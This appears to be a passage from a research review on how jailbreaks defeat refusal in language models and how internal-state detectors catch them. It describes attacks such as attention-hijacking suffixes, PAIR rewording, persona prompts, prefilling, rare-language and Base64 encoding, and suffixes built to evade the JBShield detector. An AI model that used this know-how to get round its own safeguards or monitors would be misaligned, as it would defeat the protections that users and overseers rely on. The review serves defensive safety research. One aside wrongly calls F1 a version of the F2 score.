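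They then looked at attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. The eight heads that contributed most to the refusal direction normally drew on the harmful request, but when the adversarial suffix was added, they drew on that instead.

Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) studied this on a much larger scale in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*. They generated 1,200 suffixes for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and combined them with 741 harmful instructions to make nearly 900,000 prompts.

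The researchers first blocked attention from the suffix to the template tokens, the few tokens just before the reply begins, in 1,000 successful jailbreaks. Nearly all of the jailbreaks then failed. Blocking attention from the suffix to other parts of the text, such as the reply, made them fail only occasionally. The researchers then ran the reverse test on 300 pairs of attacks, each with one successful and one failed attack using the same instruction. When they copied the attention output at the template tokens from the successful attack into the failed one, most of the failed attacks succeeded. A suffix therefore acts mostly through the template tokens.

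To compare the influence of the suffix with that of the request, Ben-Tov and colleagues defined a dominance score. Let $\mathbf{y}$ be the total attention output at the last template token and $\mathbf{y}_{\text{part}}$ the contribution from one part of the prompt:

$$D_{\text{part}} = \frac{\mathbf{y}_{\text{part}} \cdot \mathbf{y}}{\|\mathbf{y}\|^2}$$

The scores of all the parts add up to 1. If the suffix contributes $(3, 1)$ and the request contributes $(1, -1)$, the total is $(4, 0)$, so the suffix scores 12/16, or 0.75, and the request scores 0.25.

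Optimised suffixes scored more than 1.5 times as high as other text in the same position, including random strings, irrelevant facts, formatting instructions and a handwritten jailbreak. In some layers the suffix accounted for nearly all of the attention output and the request for almost none, which Ben-Tov and colleagues call hijacking.

The evidence suggests that strangeness isn't what makes these suffixes work, although they are the best example of strange strings with a known mechanism. Random strings are also strange, but they hijacked attention less. The suffixes were all unintelligible, yet they differed greatly in strength. Most worked on more than 2% of the instructions, and the strongest worked on 20% to 60%. Suffixes that worked on more instructions also tended to hijack attention more strongly, with a rank correlation of 0.55 in the layer where the relationship was clearest.

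The researchers then tried to stop the attack by weakening the hijacking. They ranked the attention links from the user's text to the template tokens by attention weight and cut the top 1% to a tenth of their strength. They tested this on 1,500 suffix prompts per model, about 60% of which had succeeded before the change.

| Model | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 2 billion parameters | 60.0% | 9.3% |
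| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 60.0% | 16.3% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 60.0% | 23.7% |

The models' scores on two tests of general ability fell by at most about two percentage points. The intervention does not depend on how improbable the text is, so its success is strong evidence that hijacking causes these jailbreaks. When the researchers instead rewarded hijacking during the search for suffixes on Gemma 2, the average suffix worked on 21% of instructions, up from 11%.

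Strangeness could still have an indirect role. Ben-Tov and colleagues don't explain why certain tokens attract so much attention, and rare tokens may attract more of it than common ones. Comparing the dominance and surprisal of the 1,200 suffixes would be a simple way to test this. Hijacking can't fully explain jailbreaks, because the handwritten jailbreak in the comparison was much less dominant.

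### Recognising harm and refusing it

A model may comply with a harmful request because it doesn't represent the request as harmful, or because it does but still fails to refuse. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for these two failures in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They computed the same difference of averages at two positions, following earlier work that had separated the harmfulness and refusal signals. The difference at the last token of the user's request gives a harmfulness direction, and the difference at the template tokens gives a refusal direction.

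In Llama's middle layers the two directions nearly coincide, but in its late layers they are almost perpendicular, so a prompt can activate one without the other. Chua and colleagues measured both for successful jailbreaks of three types and found a different pattern for each:

| Type of jailbreak | Harmfulness direction | Refusal direction |
|---|---|---|
| A persona that the model is told to adopt | Active | Suppressed |
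| The request reworded by another language model | Suppressed | Active |
| The request disguised as a programming task | Suppressed | Suppressed |

The reworded requests are the odd case because the refusal direction was active on them, yet the model still gave harmful help. They came from PAIR, an automated attack in which one language model keeps rewording a request until another complies. The paper states in its list of contributions that successful attacks suppress the refusal direction, which doesn't fit its result for PAIR.

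Both signals came back strongly once the model had begun its harmful reply to the persona prompts and the reworded requests. Chua and colleagues think this was too late to change the course of the reply. They then fine-tuned the models so that harmful text would activate both directions together, in the prompt and in the reply. Average attack success fell by a factor of 4.67 on Llama and 4.75 on Qwen. But the fine-tuning also trained the models directly on refusals, so linking the two directions may not explain the whole improvement.

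Persona prompts and reworded requests produce opposite patterns inside the model, even though both are written in ordinary, readable language. How unusual they are therefore can't easily explain the difference. A better explanation is that a persona leaves the request recognisable and gives the model a reason to comply, while rewording makes the request itself look harmless.

A request without the trigger words discussed earlier could also look harmless to the model. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026) tested how much models rely on such words by comparing AdvBench requests that contain them with ones that don't. Qwen2.5-1.5B refused 100% of both groups, and a probe for harmfulness gave them almost identical scores (0.983 and 0.982). SmolLM2, a small model that refuses less reliably, refused 66% of requests with trigger words and 59% of those without. A lack of trigger words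 is therefore not enough on its own to defeat refusal. But Kwon compared existing requests rather than rewriting them, so even those without trigger words kept AdvBench's blunt phrasing, which the models may have learned to refuse.

Rare languages are the best test of text that is unusual relative to safety training. Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026), in *Minionese*, translated 385 harmful requests into 17 languages and paired each with a harmless request of similar length and structure. They treat refusal as a threshold on the refusal direction:

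$$\hat{\mathbf{r}} \cdot \mathbf{h}(x) > \tau$$

Llama 3.1 8B failed to refuse, on average, about 8% of harmful requests in English and four other widely used languages, but over 70% in the nine languages with the least training text. In Swahili, Hindi, Turkish and Indonesian, probes could still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, with an AUROC of at least 0.85. Ifebi and colleagues conclude that the models represent the harm in these languages, but too little of that signal reaches the refusal direction. In Yoruba and Zulu, the probes fell close to chance in the late layers, so the model seems to lose the information about harm itself.

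This pattern, in which the model understands the request but doesn't refuse it, is what mismatched generalisation would produce. But Ifebi and colleagues trained a separate probe for each language, and a probe can pick up differences that the model never uses. They also counted every response that wasn't a refusal as a success, although Nguyen and colleagues found that many such responses to requests in rare languages only translate the request.

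When the researchers converted Yoruba into Latin letters, Qwen2.5's success rate fell from 75% to 0%. Yoruba already uses Latin letters, so the conversion should have changed little, and the drop suggests a fault in the data or the scoring. The study also groups languages by how much training text exists, which is only a rough guide to how improbable a particular prompt is.

### More than one direction

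Several studies from 2026 suggest that refusal depends on more than one direction, so explaining a jailbreak may take more than explaining how it suppresses a single direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), for instance, found separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, such as refusing for safety reasons and refusing because the model lacks an ability. It also reports that steering along any of these directions has much the same effect, increasing refusals of harmful requests but also of harmless ones.

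Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, accept that refusal involves several features, but found that these features don't serve as backups for one another. Removing one direction sharply raised attack success in all four models they tested. The six kinds of jailbreak they measured all reduced the activity of the refusal direction, by up to 83%. These included unreadable suffixes, role-play templates, persuasive rewrites and requests with reversed word order.

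Coalson and Hong then trained models to refuse in several independent ways. They found a refusal direction, removed it, trained the model to refuse without it, and repeated this up to ten times, removing all the earlier directions each time. On Llama 3 8B, the average success rate of the six attacks fell from 10.9% to 0.5%. Even with all ten directions removed, the retrained model gave harmful help on only 1% of plain harmful requests.

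The attacks still weakened the first five directions in the retrained Llama, by 10% to 58%, but no attack suppressed them all. The other five were barely active on any prompt. The pattern across attacks is awkward for the idea that strangeness suppresses refusal:

| Attack on the retrained Llama 3 8B | Reduction in the first two directions | Reduction in the next three |
|---|---|---|
| Unreadable suffixes | 10% to 15% | 10% to 15% |
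| Readable attacks (AutoDAN and PAIR) | 53% to 58% | 25% to 45% |

The unreadable text suppressed refusal least. AutoDAN, an automated search that evolves readable prompts, suppressed refusal but obtained harmful help on none of 200 requests, before or after the retraining. These figures come from a model trained to resist suppression, so the ranking may differ in ordinary models.

PAIR weakened the refusal direction in Coalson and Hong's study, but the direction was active on PAIR's prompts in the study by Chua and colleagues. This might be because Chua and colleagues plotted only successful attacks at one late layer, while Coalson and Hong averaged across layers. Papers can also use the term "refusal direction" for different quantities. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026), for example, subtracts the average activation for prompts that the model answered from the average for prompts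 that it refused, instead of comparing harmful prompts with harmless ones.

Kwon tested whether any single direction could separate the harmful requests a model would refuse from those it would answer. The experiment used prefilling, an attack in which someone writes the opening words of the model's reply and lets the model continue. Given the same weak opening each time, Qwen2.5-1.5B refused 41 of 70 harmful requests and answered the other 29. Because all the requests were harmful, a direction that separated the two groups would reflect the decision to refuse rather than the presence of harm.

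No single direction separated them well. The best one had an AUROC of 0.727, which is probably too high because Kwon picked it after searching every layer and four token positions. A probe using all the activations at once reached about 0.85. The activations therefore contain much of the information about the decision, but it is spread over several directions. The size of the gap between the two scores is uncertain because there were only 70 requests, and Kwon's 95% interval for it runs from 0.05 to 0.33.

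On SmolLM2, a single direction did as well as the full probe. Within the Qwen family, the full probe did better, although the best single direction improved with model size, from 0.76 for the smallest model to 0.85 for one with 7 billion parameters.

Kwon's result is compatible with that of Arditi and colleagues. Removing a direction can disable refusal even if natural variation along that direction doesn't determine which borderline requests the model refuses.

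#### Features that a jailbreak holds down

A direction summarises thousands of numbers, so researchers have also looked for smaller parts. *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations* (Swain and Dutta, 2026) uses transcoders, separate networks that break a layer's computation into many features. Ideally, each feature responds to one kind of content. About 99% of the features are inactive on any given prompt. Swain and Dutta point out that a feature can be inactive because nothing in the prompt calls for it, or because other features are suppressing it.

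Researchers selected 50 features in each of five models that were more active on refused requests than on harmless ones, and switched them off one at a time. Between 78% and 100% of these features turned at least one refusal into compliance. One reversal is a weak test, but some features had a large effect. In Gemma 3 4B, switching off one feature reversed 82.5% of the refusals tested.

Swain and Dutta then used PAIR to reword refused requests until they succeeded, and compared the features before and after. Among the features that their method ranked highest, suppression from other features rose two- to fourfold, and activity fell by as much as 80%. Of the 30 features reported for three chat models, 20 became less active and 10 became more active. The feature behind the 82.5% figure was 16% more active under attack, so a jailbreak doesn't necessarily suppress a feature that is essential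 to refusal.

Comparing only refused originals with successful rewrites can't establish that suppressing features causes compliance, because failed rewrites might suppress the same features. Swain and Dutta partly addressed this by amplifying the features that do the suppressing, without changing the prompt. At eight times their normal strength, these features reduced the target feature's activity by 42% on average and reversed 29% of refusals, compared with 5% for random features amplified instead. Suppression can therefore cause compliance. However, restoring a single suppressed feature on a jailbreak prompt rarely brought refusal back.

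#### Explaining one jailbreak at a time

It usually takes several changes to bring refusal back. Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*, looked for the smallest set of changes that would make a model refuse a particular jailbreak it had answered. Their method, LOCA, works in four steps:

1. It pairs the tokens of the jailbreak with those of the original request, which the model refused.
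2. It estimates which single feature, at which token, would bring the model's next-word predictions closest to those for the original request.
3. It sets that feature to its value in the original request.
4. It recalculates the estimates and repeats.

On Llama 3.1 8B, this restored refusal after about six changes on average, while two earlier methods usually failed even after 20. The number of changes needed suggests that refusal depends on a few factors inside the model, not just one, at least for one jailbreak at a time.

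In one case study, a readable AutoDAN prompt told Llama it was operating in a special developer mode. Strengthening a middle-layer feature that responds to harmful requests and weakening another that responds to harmless requests for computer code was enough to restore refusal. Kumar and Ahuja infer that the developer-mode story made the request resemble an ordinary coding task. If so, the jailbreak worked because the request looked familiar, which is nearly the opposite of the popular explanation that jailbreaks work because they are unusual.

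The interpretation depends on researchers' feature labels, which can be wrong. In an earlier layer, refusal returned only after LOCA strengthened a feature associated with harmless questions, and Kumar and Ahuja couldn't explain why. They also judged refusal mainly by whether the reply began with the same token as the original refusal. A model can begin as if to refuse and then comply, so six changes may sometimes be too few to restore refusal.

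### Where surprisal would have to come in

The popular explanation is right only if a prompt's improbability weakens the signals that refusal depends on, and the weakened signals make the model comply. There is good evidence for the second step, because researchers have changed the signals directly and seen refusal change. The first step seems to be untested. None of the well-known results about refusal directions includes a measurement of how surprising the prompts were, though a study that tested this could easily go unnoticed among so many papers on jailbreaks.

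*Furina* (2026) found that suffixes, readable rewrites and multi-turn attacks all raise the entropy of a model's output, but that entropy measures the model's uncertainty about its reply, not how improbable the prompt is.

Prefilling is the clearest evidence that refusal can fail without any change in the prompt's surprisal. It adds a few ordinary words of agreement to the start of the reply and leaves the prompt, and therefore the prompt's surprisal, unchanged. Yet it cut refusals by Qwen2.5-1.5B from 100% to 3%. When the model complied, it had still represented the request as harmful. The harmfulness probe, which reads the prompt before the reply begins, gave the requests that the model answered an average score of 0.975 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.055 for harmless prompts.

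Kwon traced part of the effect to the model's tendency to continue text. Blocking attention from the early part of the reply to the added opening raised the refusal rate from 3% to 24%, while blocking an equal amount of attention to other tokens gave a rate of about 1%. In a version of the model with no safety training, the same block cut harmful continuations from 64% to 25%, so the opening makes them more likely even when there is no refusal to suppress. This fits the conflict between plausible continuation and safety that Wei and colleagues described. However, prefilling needs an interface that lets users write the start of a reply, so these results do little to explain why a strange prompt might work in an ordinary chat.

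None of this rules out a smaller role for surprisal. Prompts can suppress refusal for several reasons, and improbable wording may be one of them. Testing it would take many versions of each harmful request, with a measurement of how strongly each version activates the refusal direction. If $c_{ij}$ is that activation for version $j$ of request $i$, and the other symbols have the same meaning as in the earlier equation for rewriting experiments, then

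$$c_{ij} = \alpha_i + \beta s_{ij} + \gamma w_{ij} + \delta \ell_{ij} + \text{error}$$

A clearly negative $\beta$ would mean that more surprising wording goes with a weaker refusal signal, even among versions of the same length with the same number of explicit words. The researchers could then take the strange versions that succeeded and restore the refusal signal to its level in the plain request. If the model refused again, surprising wording could plausibly lead to compliance by weakening that signal. If $\beta$ were near zero, any effect of strange wording on compliance would have to come through some other mechanism.

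The experiment would take little extra computation, because an open model already computes the probability of every token when it processes a prompt. Kwon has already tested whether prompt length or the number of alarming words predicted which of the 70 requests the model answered, and both did about as well as guessing. Surprisal could be added to the same comparison.

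## Detectors that look for outliers in the model's internal state

A jailbreak that weakens refusal changes the model's activations, so a detector can look for that change instead of analyzing the text. Outlier detectors learn what normal inputs look like and flag whatever is far from them, while probes learn from labelled attacks and flag inputs that resemble them. Only outlier detectors test whether jailbreaks are unusual. A probe can work even if jailbreaks are no more unusual than a question about tax law, as long as they have something in common.

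Real systems often mix the two. The detector that Ganguly and colleagues fitted to about 40,000 harmless prompts is purely an outlier detector, but it reads embeddings of the text rather than the activations of the model under attack. The five detectors below, all from 2026, read a model's internal state, but their developers all used harmful prompts at some stage, so none of them cleanly tests outlier detection alone.

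### Mahalanobis distance

An outlier detector needs a measure of distance. Straight-line distance works poorly on activations, because they vary much more in some directions than in others and many of them rise and fall together. The Mahalanobis distance corrects for both. Let $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ be the average of the reference points and $\Sigma$ their covariance matrix, which records how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together:

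$$d(\mathbf{x}) = \sqrt{(\mathbf{x}-\boldsymbol{\mu})^\top \Sigma^{-1} (\mathbf{x}-\boldsymbol{\mu})}$$

Suppose a detector takes two readings from each prompt. On normal prompts both readings average 0 and have a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.8:

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.8 \\ 0.8 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The points $(2, 2)$ and $(2, -2)$ are both 2.8 from the average in a straight line, but their Mahalanobis distances are 2.1 and 6.3. The first prompt has two high readings, which often occur together. The second has one high and one low reading, a combination that normal prompts almost never produce, although neither reading is unusual on its own.

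This distance is closely related to probability. If the reference points follow a bell curve in several dimensions, then

$$-\ln p(\mathbf{x}) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,d(\mathbf{x})^2 + \text{constant}$$

Flagging large distances is therefore the same as flagging low probability densities. Inputs from a different source can pass if they vary less than the reference set, as the house numbers did with Nalisnick and colleagues' image models.

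Applying the formula to raw activations takes a lot of data. The covariance matrix for a vector of 4,096 numbers has about 8.4 million distinct entries, and a few hundred prompts are not enough to estimate them accurately. So researchers usually reduce the activations to a few informative measurements first.

### Outliers in the refusal signal

In *Revisiting JBShield*, Derya and Sunar (2026) reduced the activations of Llama 3 8B to 15 readings. They began by breaking an existing detector, JBShield, which flags a prompt only if its activations score high for both "toxic" and "jailbreak". JBShield is a probe, since it needs about 30 examples of each type of attack. They changed the search for adversarial suffixes to also lower the toxic score. Up to 53% of the resulting suffixes got harmful help from the model without setting off JBShield, whose developers had reported a 0% success rate for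 suffix attacks on this model.

Their replacement measures how closely the activations align with the refusal direction. For layer $l$ and token position $p$, the reading is a cosine similarity:

$$F_{l,p}(x) = \cos\left(\mathbf{r}_l, \mathbf{h}_l^{(p)}(x)\right)$$

Three layers and the last five tokens give 15 readings per prompt. Derya and Sunar took these readings from 100 harmless instructions and 100 plainly worded harmful requests, and computed a separate average and covariance for each group. A new prompt gets the smaller of its two Mahalanobis distances:

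$$M(x) = \min\left(d_{\text{harmless}}(x),\, d_{\text{harmful}}(x)\right)$$

The detector flags the prompt if $M(x)$ exceeds the 95th percentile of the scores in the two calibration groups. "Normal" therefore includes plain harmful requests, which the model is supposed to refuse by itself. The detector looks for a refusal signal that matches neither an ordinary question nor an ordinary harmful request. It is an outlier detector because it needs no jailbreaks for calibration, but it does use harmful prompts, which help define the refusal direction and make up one of the two groups.

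The new suffixes had a median score of 7.1, against 2.7 for both harmless and plain harmful prompts. The detector flagged all 164 of them at a false-positive setting of 5%, and 133 (81%) at 1%. Derya and Sunar had designed it after studying these very attacks, though, so the result says little about unseen ones. A better test used nine other attacks, with 50 prompts each and no recalibration:

| Attack | Share flagged |
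|---|---|
| Request encoded in Base64 | 100% |
| Request translated into Zulu | 100% |
| Request split into fragments (DrAttack) | 100% |
| Request replaced by indirect clues (Puzzler) | 100% |
| Template plus a suffix from random search | 100% |
| Jailbreaks that people posted online | 96% |
| Suffix search guided by gradients | 88% |
| Readable prompts evolved by a search (AutoDAN) | 72% |
| Requests reworded by a language model (PAIR) | 58% |

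The detector did worst on two readable attacks, which is consistent with fluent jailbreaks lying closer to normal prompts. But it flagged nearly all of the jailbreaks posted online, which are also readable. Length could be part of the reason, because these jailbreaks tend to be long, while the harmless instructions used for calibration are mostly short.

The perfect scores for Zulu and Base64 are hard to interpret because the test included no harmless prompts in either form. A harmless question in Zulu, such as one about the weather, is also very unlike 100 English instructions. If the detector would flag it too, it is detecting a foreign language rather than an attack.

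The 5% false-alarm setting applies to harmless and plain harmful prompts combined, in equal numbers, so the rate among harmless prompts alone would be 10% if all the false alarms fell on them. The calibration and test prompts also came from the same two datasets, so the setting is weak evidence of the false-alarm rate on code or harmless role-play. In a separate experiment on how many calibration prompts the detector needs, Derya and Sunar used the test prompts themselves to set the threshold. Their finding that 20 prompts per group are enough to catch at least 97% of the new suffixes is therefore probably optimistic.

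An outlier among these 15 readings is a prompt with an unusual refusal signal, not necessarily unusual text. The new suffixes pushed the signal close to zero at layer 18, but by layer 32 it had moved back towards the pattern of a harmful request. The detector caught the suffixes because of this inconsistency between layers, which could arise whether or not improbable wording caused the weaker refusal. Attackers who know how such a detector works can search for prompts that evade it.

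### Separating the framing from the goal

Many fluent jailbreaks keep a harmful goal and change only its presentation, for example by setting it in a film script. In *Hiding in Plain Text*, Farzam, Behabahani and colleagues (2026) built a detector, FrameShield, with which they tried to isolate the model's internal representation of that presentation and look for outliers in it.

They first trained a small network that turns a model's activations into two vectors, one for the goal and one for the framing. The training data were 6,269 prompts, most of them GPT-4.1's variations on PAIR jailbreaks and harmless requests. Training pulled the goal vectors together for pairs of prompts with the same goal in different framings, and the framing vectors together for pairs with different goals in the same framing. It also discouraged the goal and framing vectors from pointing the same way, and required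 that together they could reconstruct the original activations.

The outlier score uses only the framing vector. Farzam and colleagues took about 1,200 harmless prompts and rescaled their framing vectors into coordinates $z_1, \dots, z_k$ that are uncorrelated and have a variance of 1. In these coordinates the squared Mahalanobis distance is simply the sum of all the squares. FrameShield leaves out the first $r$ coordinates, which account for 80% of the variation among harmless framings:

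$$s(x) = \sum_{i=r+1}^{k} z_i(x)^2$$

In the two-dimensional example, the direction in which both readings rise together accounts for 90% of the variation, so this score would leave that direction out. The point $(2, 2)$ would score 0 and the point $(2, -2)$ would score 40. An extreme framing can therefore pass, but only if it is extreme in the ways that harmless framings usually vary.

FrameShield is a hybrid because its last step is outlier detection, but the features that step uses came partly from jailbreaks. One of its two versions also uses harmful prompts to choose which layer to read.

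FrameShield may also be partly detecting harmful topics rather than framing. On Llama 3 8B, the framing explained 22% of the variance in the framing vector, and the goal explained 18%. The published examples of harmless prompts also use film scripts and novels, much like the harmful ones. If two prompts have the same framing, only information about the goal left in the framing vector can separate them.

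Across eight models, the version that reads the last layer classified 58% to 82% of prompts correctly, and the version that chooses a layer 74% to 94%. JBShield managed 59% to 75%. Farzam and colleagues set the threshold so that about 5% of harmless framings should exceed it, but they report accuracy and F1 for these tests and not the false-positive rate. F1 is a version of the F2 score that weights precision and recall equally:

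$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{attacks caught}}{2 \times \text{attacks caught} + \text{false alarms} + \text{attacks missed}}$$

Accuracy and F1 give a rough estimate of the unreported false-positive rate. On Llama 2 7B, the last-layer version had an accuracy of 0.58 and an F1 of 0.70. If half the test prompts were harmless, it caught about 98% of the jailbreaks and flagged about 82% of the harmless prompts. On Llama 3 8B, the same calculation gives 68% and 4%. The threshold evidently didn't produce the intended 5% false-positive rate on every model.

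A second comparison, on the original PAIR prompts, is harder to trust. FrameShield's accuracy on Llama 3 8B was 96%, against 60% for Llama Guard, a classifier from Meta. But FrameShield's F1 was 0.86, which at that accuracy is possible only if less than a fifth of the test prompts were harmful. Llama Guard's F1 was 0.75, which at its accuracy requires that more than half were. Unless F1 was defined differently for each system, they were tested on different mixes of prompts. Both comparisons also use PAIR prompts or variations on them, which also shaped the framing vector, so neither tests an unseen kind of attack.

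### Changes in uncertainty across the prompt

A third approach tracks the model's uncertainty as it reads. In June 2026, Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (2026), in *What Intermediate Layers Know*, applied a technique called the logit lens to three models, including Llama-3.1-8B. It feeds the activations of a middle layer into the model's final prediction step, which shows what the model would predict if it stopped there. For layer $\ell$ and position $t$, they computed the entropy of that prediction over every token $v$ in the vocabulary:

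$$H_t^{(\ell)} = -\sum_{v} p^{(\ell)}(v \mid x_1, \dots, x_t)\,\ln p^{(\ell)}(v \mid x_1, \dots, x_t)$$

Each prompt gives a series of entropies, one per position. The researchers compared static summaries, such as the average, with measures of trend. One of these is Kendall's $\tau$, which is the share of all position pairs in which entropy rises minus the share in which it falls. The series 3.0, 2.5, 2.6, 1.9 has one rising pair and five falling pairs, so $\tau$ is −0.67. Reversing the series changes $\tau$ to +0.67 but leaves the average at 2.5. A simpler measure, monotonicity, is the share of steps from one position to the next that go in the direction typical of harmful prompts.

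These are the AUROCs for separating AdvBench requests from ordinary chat messages, at a layer about 69% of the way through each model:

| Measure | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average entropy | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.62 |
| Highest entropy | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.58 |
| Kendall's $\tau$ | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Monotonicity | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.74 |

On Llama the trends clearly beat the static summaries, but on Qwen the plain average did better than Kendall's $\tau$. The signal also depended on depth. Kendall's $\tau$ on Llama fell from 0.80 at the middle layer to 0.72 at the last, over six pairings of harmless and harmful datasets.

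A prompt's perplexity depends only on the average surprisal of the tokens that actually appear in it. Entropy is the average surprisal over all possible next tokens, weighted by the probabilities the model gives them. Suppose the model gives one word a probability of 0.97 and three others 0.01 each. The entropy is 0.17 whichever word follows, but the surprisal is 0.03 for the likely word and 4.6 for any of the others. Perplexity also ignores the order of the surprisal values, while an entropy trend depends on how values change along the prompt. A prompt can therefore have an unusual entropy trend and ordinary perplexity.

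However, the results don't show that entropy trends detect jailbreaks, because the harmful prompts were plain requests from three standard test sets (AdvBench, HarmBench and StrongREJECT), without any jailbreak technique. The Llama and Gemma models were base versions with no safety training, so their signal can't reflect refusal. The score needs no training, but the researchers used labelled prompts to learn whether rising or falling entropy signals harm. Entropy tended to fall on harmful prompts in Llama and Qwen and to rise in Gemma.

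JailbreakBench includes harmless requests that resemble harmful ones in style and subject, such as a request for advice on protecting one's work from piracy. With these as the harmless set, the average AUROC for monotonicity on Llama dropped from 0.94 to 0.35, worse than guessing. When StrongREJECT was the harmful set, it was 0.09, meaning that the harmless request received the more harmful-looking score in about nine out of ten comparisons. Nikolenko and colleagues conclude that the score reflects how a prompt is built rather than whether it is harmful.

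Prompt length is an obvious possible confound. A model has little context for the first few tokens of a prompt, so its uncertainty may change quickly at the start and then settle. That early change would make up much of the series for a one-sentence request but very little of it for a long chat message. The researchers leave comparisons with length, topic and perplexity to future work.

### Internal states and perplexity on the same data

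Azov, Rivlin and Shtar (2026), in *SALLIE*, compared a hidden-state detector with a perplexity filter based on GPT-2. SALLIE, developed at the software company Intuit, is a probe. It stores the activations of about 65,000 labelled prompts and images, of which about 20,000 are attacks. For a new prompt it finds the $k$ stored examples whose last-token activations are most similar, and computes the share that are attacks:

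$$p^{(l)}(x) = \frac{\text{attacks among the } k \text{ nearest examples at layer } l}{k}$$

It then averages this share over a range of layers. A harmless poem in Finnish might lie far from every stored example. An outlier detector would probably flag the poem, but this method would pass it if the nearest examples were harmless.

For each detector, the researchers chose the threshold that missed the fewest attacks while flagging at most 0.1% of the harmless prompts in a validation set. These are the results on separate text prompts:

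| Detector | "Jailbreaks" flagged | Prompt injections flagged | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 perplexity filter | 1% | 33% | 33% |
| SALLIE on Phi-3.5 | 61% | 68% | 0.5% |
| SALLIE on Gemma 3 | 80% | 75% | 6% |
| SALLIE on SmolVLM2 | 70% | 24% | 0.2% |

The first column is weaker evidence against the perplexity filter than it looks. The 313 "jailbreaks" are requests from StrongREJECT, and Azov and colleagues describe no attempt to disguise them. Plain harmful requests are ordinary English, so their perplexity gives no reason to flag them. SALLIE did better there because it had learned to recognise harmful content.

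The injections make a fairer comparison, because the harmless prompts are their counterparts from the same three sources. The perplexity filter flagged 33% of both, so it did no better than chance at telling them apart. SALLIE on Phi-3.5 flagged 68% of the injections and almost none of the counterparts, but it had the advantage of training on 10,000 other injections from the same benchmark. GPT-4.1 mini, which read the text and judged it, did better. It flagged 99% of the injections and 93% of the harmful requests, with no false alarms.

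Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal*, made a similar comparison with real jailbreaks. Their detector, SALO, is a probe trained on about 5,500 labelled harmful and harmless prompts, from which they had removed known jailbreaks. They set every threshold so that 10% of the harmless prompts in XSTest would exceed it. XSTest contains harmless questions that sound harmful, along with genuinely harmful ones. These are the results on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

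| Detector | Plain requests flagged | Prefilling flagged | Suffixes flagged | AutoDAN flagged | AUROC on XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | 0% | 44% | 100% | 67% | 0.48 |
| Refusal direction, last token only | 13% | 17% | 0.4% | 18% | 0.90 |
| Refusal direction, average of all tokens | 32% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.49 |
| SALO | 98% | 99% | 85% | 100% | 0.95 |

The perplexity filter did better than SALO on unreadable suffixes and worse on everything else. Its results on readable attacks varied widely between models. It flagged 67% of the AutoDAN prompts made for Llama, 33% of those made for Qwen2.5 and none of those made for Mistral.

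SALO's high catch rates don't measure how many successful jailbreaks it would stop. Without a defence, only about 12% of the suffix attacks on Llama obtained harmful help, and SALO missed 15% of all the suffix attacks. The successful attacks could therefore all have been among those it missed, though that would be a strange coincidence.

### Where in the network to read

The two middle rows of the SALO comparison show detectors that use the same kind of direction but read different tokens. The one that reads only the last token missed nearly every suffix attack, as expected if suffixes work by suppressing refusal just before the reply. The one that averages over all tokens flagged every disguised request but only 32% of the plain ones, and it couldn't tell harmful from harmless questions in XSTest, so it was probably responding to the form of the attacks.

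To find a better place to look, Hu and colleagues copied activations from a harmful prompt into a nearly identical harmless one and checked whether the model then refused. In one example, the only difference was "bomb" in one prompt and "cake" in the other. Copying had the largest effect in the middle layers, at the token just after the harmful word. On Llama 3.2 3B, copying that token's activations across three layers caused refusal in over 60% of cases at the most effective depth, compared with about 30% for the token at the end of the prompt.

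The position matters because a language model of this type reads from left to right. The activations for each token depend only on that token and the ones before it:

$$\mathbf{h}_i = f(x_1, \dots, x_i)$$

A suffix therefore can't change the activations of the request itself, but a role-play placed before the request can, and so can rewording the request.

SALO scans about ten middle layers at every token and keeps the strongest response. Keeping the average instead reduced detection of AutoDAN on Llama from 100% to 0% and detection of suffixes from 85% to 75%. This is better evidence that position matters than the comparison with the last token, because the rest of the design stayed the same. The choice of layers mattered less. On Qwen2.5 7B, narrowing the range to layers 10 to 15 left detection of suffixes at 86% but lowered the AUROC on XSTest from 0.95 to 0.86.

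The last tokens are still useful, however. Derya and Sunar's detector read only the last five and flagged 88% of ordinary suffix attacks. Checking whether several readings fit together can apparently recover a signal that a single direction misses, although the detectors were tested with different thresholds and harmless prompts, so their results can't be compared directly.

The two detectors differ most clearly on encoded requests. Hu and colleagues warn that SALO may miss a Base64 prompt that the model can't decode, because the model then never represents the request as harmful. Derya and Sunar's detector flagged every Base64 prompt. An outlier detector can react to the encoding alone, even if the model doesn't understand the request, and would do so just as readily if the request were harmless.

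### Telling attacks apart from datasets

A detector can score well by learning which dataset a prompt came from. If the attacks are all long and the harmless prompts short, a program that counts tokens will separate them perfectly without learning anything about jailbreaks. The five detectors faced this problem to different degrees:

| Detector | Kind | Harmless test prompts | Harmful test prompts |
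|---|---|---|---|
| Derya and Sunar's replacement for JBShield | Outlier detector, calibrated partly on plain harmful requests | Everyday instructions | Suffix attacks and nine other jailbreaks |
| FrameShield | Outlier score on features learned partly from jailbreaks | Harmless requests, many in fictional framings | PAIR jailbreaks and variations on them |
| Entropy trends | Fixed score whose direction came from labelled prompts | Chat messages and other harmless prompts | Plain harmful requests |
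| SALLIE | Probe trained on labelled attacks | Questions, instructions and hotel reviews | Plain harmful requests, and injections from the same sources as the harmless prompts |
| SALO | Probe trained on labelled harmful requests | Questions that sound harmful | Plain harmful requests and three jailbreaks |

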